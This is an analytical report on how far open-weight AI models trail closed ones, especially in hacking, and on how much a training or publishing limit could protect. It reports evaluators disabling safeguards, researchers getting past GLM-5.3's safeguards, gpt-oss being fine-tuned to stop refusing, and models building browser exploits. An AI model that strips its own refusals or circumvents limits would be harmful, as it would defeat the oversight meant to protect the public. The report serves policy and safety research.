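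On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In tests AISI had published earlier, a version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. K3 was about three months behind GPT-5.5 if one successful run is enough to count, but by July no open model had completed the attack as reliably as the best closed models.

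The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They called the results preliminary and gave a wide margin of error.

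The institutes did not convert the result into a lag in months. An evaluator can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up, so an average of measured lags leaves out the capability levels that open models have not reached yet. If those levels take longer to reach, the average is too low.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon closed part of the distance. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That was still more than 20 points below the American average from July. On CyberGym, which tests how well models reason about software flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the 83.8% Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored at launch. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced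 bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

Outside tests gave similar results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more practical experiment from October. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

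Epoch also publishes a cybersecurity version of its index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160 on it. GPT-5.4, from March, had scored 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, 162, so they put the best open model six to seven months behind. By then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

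This estimate looks longer than AISI's because the two groups counted differently. Mantell and Stewart counted back from October. Z.ai had planned to publish the weights at the end of August, when GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were about six and four months old. AISI counts the time between releases, which puts Epoch's result within AISI's range of four to seven months.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, had "now arrived". Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of an open rival. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview.

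Whether open models trail further in a particular skill than in general ability seems to depend on the developer and the tests. Epoch's figures suggest a larger gap in hacking, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Its overall ability was six months behind, while its hacking skills matched those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

### Tests that developers cannot see

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or on similar ones. The scores then rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure. A private benchmark, whose owner keeps the questions secret, makes this harder.

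A comparison of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026 found that open models trailed by about four to six months on the nine public ones and by eight to ten on the eight private ones. It applied the method described above at many scores, spaced five percentage points apart on most benchmarks, and measured how long open models took to match closed ones at each score. This gave about 110 measurements in all. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and had grown since then on both kinds of benchmark.

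Training on the test is the obvious explanation for the difference, but two other factors could contribute. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to the developer of a Chinese model, and instead use an outside company that hosts it. If the host's setup is faulty, it can lower the model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have helped its models reach high scores early. Both effects would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

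Even so, a lag of eight to ten months may better reflect how open models perform on unfamiliar work than the public figures do. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test that asked models about 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained for this task.

### What the published figures leave out

Companies often have a model for months before they release it. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but did not release it until April 16, 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. A lag counted from the release date leaves out those 117 days. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders, and Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before its public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

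Nobody outside the companies knows how long they typically hold a finished model before releasing it. If the delay were two to four months, the usual estimates of the lag would rise from 3–7 months to 5–11 months. Chinese companies also hold models back, but that does not shorten the lag.

Weak testing of open models makes their lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Someone who has downloaded the weights can spend months adjusting the instructions and tools around a model, or train it further for one purpose. The lag that matters for misuse could therefore be shorter than the tests suggest, at least for people with time and skill.

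### Why open models catch up, and how much distillation explains

Open models may narrow the gap partly by learning from closed ones. In June the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 could be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Neither claim came with public proof.

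Distillation could explain why K3 did well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a company collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. The evaluators saw the American models' full hacking ability only because they had switched the safeguards off.

GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way. Z.ai improved it through post-training, without replacing the underlying model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled within about two months, so Z.ai seems to have found some other way to teach hacking skills. K3 may have scored badly because Moonshot had not made hacking a priority.

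To the extent that open developers rely on distillation, they must wait until a stronger closed model is available to copy. That would keep the lag from falling to zero and make it depend partly on what the closed companies release.

### Does "6 to 18 months" still hold?

People often quote a lag of 6 to 18 months. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of about a year sits in the middle of that range. The newer measurements mostly sit at its lower end or below it:

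| Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Public benchmarks, nine tests | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, eight tests | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks and simulated network | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI's general tests of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |
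| Length of task | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis's progress index | December 2026 | 3 months |

Current data therefore support the part of the range from 6 to about 10 months, mainly for private tests and hacking. None of these measurements reaches a year. Open models would trail unreleased closed models by more than a year only if developers held those models back for a long time before release.

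Estimates of the lag have changed since 2024 partly because their methods differ. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when Meta published it in July 2024, while Epoch estimated that year that open models trailed by about a year. People without a cluster of AI chips also still face a longer lag. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier "within a year or less".

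### What could lengthen the lag

Chinese developers depend partly on American chips in data centres abroad, and the US rule of November 2026 aims to cut off that access. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

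The lag grows between releases, so less frequent releases would raise the average. If each new model is equally far behind on the day it appears, the average lag is that distance plus half the time until the next release. Going from six months between releases to twelve would therefore add three months. The new models would probably also be weaker for lack of computing power, which would increase the lag further. But the floor depends on the best open model from any developer, so Moonshot's delay might hardly matter if Z.ai or DeepSeek kept publishing on schedule.

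A Chinese ban on publishing weights would affect all Chinese developers at once. The best American open-weight model on December 3 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the best closed models, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. Without new Chinese releases, the lag would at first grow from K3.1 Pro's level, and then depend on how fast companies like Amazon improved.

Closed companies could slow distillation by detecting customers who collect answers in bulk, or by releasing their strongest models only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Restricted release would also make the measured lag smaller than the real one, because public tests would leave out the strongest closed models.

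## How much can a limit protect, given that lag?

A limit can protect at most the lead that closed models have over open models, which is roughly four to seven months of progress. It protects all of that lead only if every developer stops on the same day, and each month between the proposal and the start of the limit reduces what it protects. These conclusions come from new arithmetic on published figures and are not findings of any of the sources.

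### A simple model

Call the frontier F, the capability floor O, the lag L (in months) and the pace of progress g (in points per month on some scale of capability). The best open-weight model today is about as capable as the best closed model was L months ago. Since then the frontier has risen by L × g, so the protected range is

F − O ≈ L × g

The protected range can be measured on Epoch AI's general index. The best score in its table rose from 147 in April 2025 (OpenAI's o3) to 159 a year later (GPT-5.5 Pro). Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month. At that rate, a four-month lag would give a protected range of 4.7 points.

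### Why months and points disagree

Epoch measured a larger gap than that. In the first months of 2026, open models trailed the frontier by four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points. Faster progress in 2026 does not explain the difference, because the best score in the table rose from 154.2 on December 11, 2025 to 159.4 on April 23, 2026, still a pace of about 14 points a year.

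The difference comes from the jumps between closed models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro and 1.9 points weaker. By then the frontier had risen 4.3 points above Gemini 3 Pro, to GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.7. The full gap was therefore about 6.1 points, but L × g estimates only the progress made after Gemini 3 Pro. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points while the lag grew by only three days.

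L × g is therefore somewhat too low. Epoch's 8 points exceed the model's 4.7 by 3.3, and this excess should stay about the same at longer lags because it depends on the size of the jumps, not the length of the lag.

| Lag | Protected range, L × g | With 3.3 points added for jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 7 months | 8.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 10 months | 11.7 points | 15.0 points |
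| 18 months | 21.0 points | 24.3 points |

Epoch's general estimate of the lag is four months, while the top of the range is seven months for hacking and ten for private tests. An eighteen-month lag, the top of the older range that people still quote, would make the protected range about three times as large as a four-month lag does. If companies hold finished models for two to four months before release, the true protected range is 2 to 5 points larger than the table shows.

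### If everyone stops at once

If every developer, open and closed, stopped training and publishing on the same day, F and O would both stay where they are, and the limit would protect the whole range between them for as long as it held. That range would be 8 points on Epoch's figures from early 2026. The lag in months would keep growing by a day every day, but it would no longer indicate anything about capability.

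The stop has to cover publishing as well as training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. If a halt to training alone had begun on August 20, Z.ai could still have published the finished model a week later, raising the best open-weight score on ExploitBench from 32% to 54%.

The range also depends on closed companies keeping their weights secret. A thief who published the strongest closed model's weights would raise the floor to the frontier in a day. People can also improve published models cheaply after a stop, so O may gradually rise even when everyone complies.

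### If only the leading closed developers stop

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stop and the open developers carry on, F stays fixed while O keeps rising until the protected range shrinks to nothing. The limit will then have only gained time. After that, the open developers hold the frontier, and a cap on the three companies does not restrain them.

The two ways of measuring the gap give different dates for when open models would catch up. If the four-month lag holds, they catch up in four months, but gaining 8 points at the usual pace would take nearly seven. Moonshot's models went from 148.2 points in late January to 151.6 in late April, about 15 points a year, so open models were not improving much faster than the frontier. Seven months looks more realistic than four, unless one open release makes a large jump.

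Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They thought that under a pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The pact would give more time because it would bind the Chinese companies that make most of the strong open models. At 14 points a year, a two-year lead equals 28 points, more than any row of the table.

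Even a few months' lag can be useful. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. But the benefit depends on how fast people install the fixes, and the lag doesn't help against a danger that nobody can fix in a few months.

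### If the limit takes months to start

Governments rarely apply a limit the day they agree on it. Suppose negotiators propose to ban everything above a level X, and the ban takes effect N months later. If X is today's frontier, open models reach it after L months. When the ban starts, the gap between X and the floor is g × (L − N). If N is larger than L, the gap is negative, so anyone can already download a model above the limit.

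| Lag | In force after 4 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | −9.3 | −16.3 |
| 7 months | +3.5 | −5.8 | −12.8 |
| 10 months | +7.0 | −2.3 | −9.3 |
| 18 months | +16.3 | +7.0 | 0 |

(The figures are points on Epoch's index, at 14 points a year.)

Negotiators could set X above today's frontier. With a four-month lag and a year of delay, X would have to be at least 9.3 points above that frontier to stay ahead of published models. Closed companies could then build models about 9 points stronger than any they have now, which may be just what the limit was supposed to prevent.

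The delays in the table are not pessimistic. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days just to gather AI chips into declared sites, which would use up a four-month lag. Among the precedents they cite, the Washington Naval Treaty took 18 months from signature to entry into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. Negotiation adds more time before signature. Trump and Xi first discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and by early December they had a dialogue and an alert channel but no proposed limit. During those months Moonshot and Z.ai published Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

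Counting chips takes months, but a freeze on publishing new weights could begin the day governments announce it, because anyone can see when weights are published. An interim freeze would bring N close to zero for the floor while negotiators worked on the rest of the agreement. Beijing would still have to hold back its own companies' releases before it knew what it would get in return.

### Testing the model on Claude Mythos Preview

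Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the model's predictions. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because of its hacking skills. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest public model at the time, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the attacks that exploit them.

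With a lag of four months, an open-weight model should have matched it by August 7, 2026. With seven months the date is November 7, with ten it is February 7, 2027, and with 18 it is October 7, 2027.

Kimi K3 came first, 111 days after the announcement, but did not match it. K3 finished the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that in the spring Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. A later version of Mythos Preview managed six. Ten runs are too few to separate one success from three, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would manage one or none in ten about 15% of the time. ExploitBench separates them much better, and K3 completed no attack on it.

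GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai published its weights at the end of August, about 4.7 months after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has a strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. They also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques. Abdullahi (2026) summarised the finding about attacks more cautiously, under the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

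Anthropic sells a rival product, so the experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) is more persuasive. The attacks let a web page read files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 could not do this using only the flaw revealed by the published security fix, because Firefox's other protections held. It found a second, unpublished flaw and combined the two. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12. Attacking real, current software in several stages is close to what Anthropic said in April was new about Mythos Preview.

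The same researchers spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, and all of them failed. They had also spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so the $1,000 per attack does not include setup costs.

On Epoch's cybersecurity index, a broader measure of hacking, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview in October.

| Lag | Predicted match | What happened |
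|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 7, 2026 | GLM-5.3 came close on building attacks three weeks later |
| 7 months | November 7, 2026 | No match on Epoch's broader index by mid-October; Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on November 4 |
| 10 months | February 7, 2027 | Too long for building attacks; possible for the broader index |
| 18 months | October 7, 2027 | Too long for building attacks |

An open model came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks between the four-month and seven-month dates, closer to the four-month one. Based on Moonshot's early figures, Ament and colleagues thought K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks. If K3.1 Pro also gained the 5 points that GLM-5.3 lacked on Epoch's index, seven months would be the right lag for hacking in general. If it did not, a rough projection points to a lag of about ten months. The best closed score on that index rose only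 about 6 points between April and October, and at that pace open models would need until late January 2027 to add 5 points to GLM-5.3's score.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview also resembles the case in which only a leading closed developer holds back, although Anthropic restricted access and did not stop training. The decision gave defenders less than five months before a model with broadly similar attacking skill was free to download. GLM-5.3 is small for its strength. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion weights and its licence as MIT, which permits almost any use. At 8 bits per weight, it needs about 320 GB and fits on five H100s, which is far below the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring.

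If Trump and Xi had proposed in Beijing in May to keep the public from getting attack capabilities like Mythos Preview's, their governments would have had until the end of August to put the limit into force. Their next summit, in Washington, was not until September.

### Where the model breaks down

The model treats capability as a single number, but open models lag by different amounts on different skills. GLM-5.3, for example, broke Firefox but failed on Chrome. A limit aimed at one dangerous skill has to be based on the lag for that skill, which can be much longer or shorter than the lag on the general index.

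Open developers can also choose which capabilities in the protected range to catch up on first. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. If other open developers do the same, the range will shrink fastest in the skills that customers want. Hacking is one of those skills, because companies pay to have their own software tested.

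Progress is not steady either. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI revised its estimate of g for hacking from a doubling every eight months in November 2025 to one every 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster pace, and AISI could not tell whether that was a new trend or a single jump. A seven-month lead multiplies capability by 1.8 at the slower pace and 2.8 at the faster one, so the same lag can protect different amounts of capability.

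Capability jumps make the timing of a limit matter a great deal. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026 and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. A universal stop just after April 7 would have protected several more points than one just before it. AISI warns that past lags do not predict when open models will repeat these particular advances. That warning also applies to the model used here, although the release of GLM-5.3 has since partly settled when that will happen.

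The limit itself may also change the lag. A one-sided stop would leave open developers that rely on distillation with nothing stronger to copy, so it could protect for more than L months. But researchers and investors who wanted to keep working at the frontier could move to companies outside the limit, which would shorten the lag. Nobody has tried such a limit, so there is no data on which effect would be larger.

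A limit announced in advance would also give open developers a deadline. A company that expected a ban on publishing in six months would have a strong incentive to release its best model in the fifth, perhaps with less safety testing than planned. The calculation here assumes that releases continue at their usual pace until the limit starts. A rush before the deadline would raise O by more than g × N, so the limit would start with a smaller protected range than the tables give.

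## Can a released model grow more capable later?

If every developer stopped training new models on the same day, the capability floor would still rise for a while. People could train released models further, including on the outputs of stronger models, or run them for longer with better tools. Researchers would keep finding ways to do this with less computation, and anyone holding the weights of a closed model trained before the limit could publish them. Most of these routes cost far less than training a new model from scratch.

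### Further training by users

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which sells programming software, built a more capable programming model from Kimi K2.5, a model with about 1 trillion weights that Moonshot had released. Cursor first trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practised realistic programming tasks and was rewarded for good solutions. The result, Composer 2, scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public programming tests. Cursor considered these scores comparable to those of the best systems, and it reached them without training a model of that size from scratch.

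Reinforcement learning can bring large gains. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on maths and science tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to training in step-by-step reasoning rather than to much more computation. Z.ai's post-training of GLM-5.3 brought a similar jump in hacking ability. The weights of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, were already public, so another company with the same practice tasks and enough chips could have made the same improvement.

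### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure how much more capable others could make its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of $1 million or more, who could not build such a model alone but could train a published one further. They took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

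They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The model's refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. It improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused, and was generally the strongest open model in the comparison. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528.

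Extra practice at hacking hardly improved the model's skill. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to general weaknesses that the practice did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model, so the company had a stake in them. The comparison also understates the capability of rival open models, because OpenAI did not give them the same extra training. But the gains were probably small mainly because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning. Post-training seems to add most when the developer has left a model's potential unused, as DeepSeek had with V3 before it made R1. In such cases, an evaluator who tests a model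 only as released could badly underestimate the capability floor.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to the models already available. A series of open models, each slightly better than the last, could raise the floor to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

### How much training fits on 16 chips?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It counts any training of a model created before the treaty as post-training, so Cursor's extra training on code would be banned if it exceeded that limit. Developers would also have to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and wait for approval. But the treaty would not monitor clusters of up to 16 H100 chips.

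Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 works at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, which gives 16 of them about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. The time to reach 10²² FLOP is then

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Reaching 10²³ FLOP takes ten times as long, about 73 days. The owner would break the reporting rule after the first week, but there would be no inspectors at the site to detect the violation.

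Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates how much computation developers used for the reinforcement learning of three published reasoning models in 2025. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an unmonitored cluster would need the following times to repeat it:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 14 months |
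| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | about 73 days |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 2 hours |

Only R1 clearly exceeds the limit of 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek's cost figure of $294,000 suggests that it used perhaps only 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia built Nemotron from Llama 3.1 405B, a model without reasoning training, and Nemotron matched R1 and o1 on benchmarks. The limit would therefore have allowed roughly the amount of reinforcement learning that made a 2024 model competitive with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

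Other kinds of post-training can take even less compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, out of 2.788 million for the whole model. Sixteen of the same chips would finish the post-training in 13 days.

The 73-day estimate is optimistic for reinforcement learning. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for Nemotron, equal to 16 chips running for a year. Epoch AI assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their speed for higher-precision arithmetic, and at that rate 16 chips would need about eight months for 10²³ FLOP. Training also takes more memory than running a model, so a small cluster could train the largest models only by adjusting a small number of added weights. The treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters would slow a patient group but not stop it.

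### Copying a stronger model

Nvidia and Microsoft needed so little reinforcement learning partly because they first used distillation. Nvidia trained Nemotron on answers from R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI therefore doubts that their figures show how much reinforcement learning it takes to advance the frontier. The figures are more relevant to the capability floor, which rises whenever an open model catches up with existing capabilities.

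Distillation can save a great deal of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from, with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but could not make them equal or better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the lags measured in 2026 fit the claim that copying alone does not overtake the original.

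If a limit stopped all new training of large models but left closed models on sale, open developers would have as long as they liked to collect their answers. The protected range would then shrink towards whatever distillation cannot transfer. Closed companies could slow this by withdrawing their strongest models from general sale, but that would remove much of the benefit of having them.

A published model can be used to train other models, and nobody can withdraw access to it. Kimi K3 is too large to run on any cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, but people with a copy could use it in a data centre to write training examples for a smaller model that does fit. DeepSeek trained smaller models this way with R1. The highest published capability would stay the same, but people outside monitored data centres could do more.

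### Better tools and longer running time

People can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* finds that letting OpenAI's reasoning models use 100 times as much computation while answering improved their benchmark results about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that adding more reinforcement learning will soon become impractical, and that further gains will have to come from longer reasoning. The draft treaty would let people run existing models for as long as they like, so they could still improve results this way.

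Extra running time does not always help. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this brought no improvement. In hacking, having the model choose among several next steps improved results by at most four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but on a live system the failures would probably give the attacker away.

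Better tools might make a released model still more capable. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, and cite research in which systems that keep track of progress and delegate parts of a task did better. These tools are ordinary software, so a training cap does not restrict them, and one good published tool would improve every downloaded copy of a model.

Running a capable model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It estimates that better methods alone lower the price about threefold a year, after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A limit on training would slow the part of that gain that comes from newer models, but not the part that comes from better software for running old ones.

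### More efficient methods

A limit measured in FLOP loosens as researchers learn to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year. If post-training improved at the same pace, the 10²³ limit would change as follows:

| Years after the limit starts | What 10²³ FLOP achieves, in today's terms | FLOP needed to match 10²³ today | Time on 16 H100s |
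|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²³ | 10²³ | 73 days |
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 24 days |
| 2 | 9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²² | 8 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 2.7 days |

R1's reinforcement learning used six times the compute the limit initially allows, but it would fit under the limit after about 20 months. By the third year, a legal post-training run would achieve nearly as much as the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. To restore the original strictness, governments would have to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's reporting threshold and which a single H100 could perform in about 43 days.

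The threefold rate is near the bottom of the published estimates. In an Epoch AI article on software progress, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a sixtyfold gain, based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Three years of tenfold annual gains would let 10²³ FLOP do the work of 10²⁶, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Three years of sixtyfold annual gains would cut the 73 days to about half a minute. That is hard to believe, so the sixtyfold rate is unlikely to last three years or apply to every kind of training.

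Ho doubts the precision of all these figures, including his own. They are based on few models, whose developers often do not disclose how much computation they used. None of the figures fully accounts for improvements in post-training. One critic argued the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Epoch's estimates. Ho also thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data, including the outputs of stronger models.

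Some of the gain in efficiency depends on scale. In one study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A training cap would prevent further gains of this kind, which need ever larger runs. The same study put progress at 2.23-fold a year for models trained with 10²³ FLOP, a rate that would loosen the limit elevenfold in three years instead of 27-fold. This is a reason to expect slower progress under a cap, but even the slower rate would quickly weaken a fixed limit.

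### Closed models trained before the limit

Publishing the strongest closed model would cause the largest sudden rise in the floor, lifting it by the whole protected range. Users could then use every other method to improve the stronger model.

Unless the limit also covered publishing weights, a company could legally release the weights of an old closed model to win customers or because the model no longer earned much.

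In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked onto a public forum about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Barnett recommends that governments watch the developer of a catastrophically dangerous model for signs that someone is taking the weights, but warns that a thief might have copied them before the surveillance began. A state that stole a model and kept it secret would not raise the floor, since nobody else could use the weights, but it would gain an advantage over the states that respected the limit.

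### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can make future open models less dangerous by filtering their training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion fragments of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A simple program flagged any document with two or more terms from a list. In some versions, a small AI model then checked the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The strictest version skipped this check and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

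The filtered models had much less knowledge of topics related to biological threats but did as well as the unfiltered models on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, largely without success. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of them.

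That attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. A treaty limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow nearly 8,000 times as much. An attacker would need far more relevant text to use all of that compute, and nobody knows how much training a filtered model would withstand.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents containing the information. They point out that someone who can find the documents could also read them without the model.

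Filtering dangerous text out of training data has to be thorough to work. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on filtered data and, during training, also repeatedly adjusted it to get worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much further training to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The model was tiny by current standards, but the method worked better as they increased the model's size.

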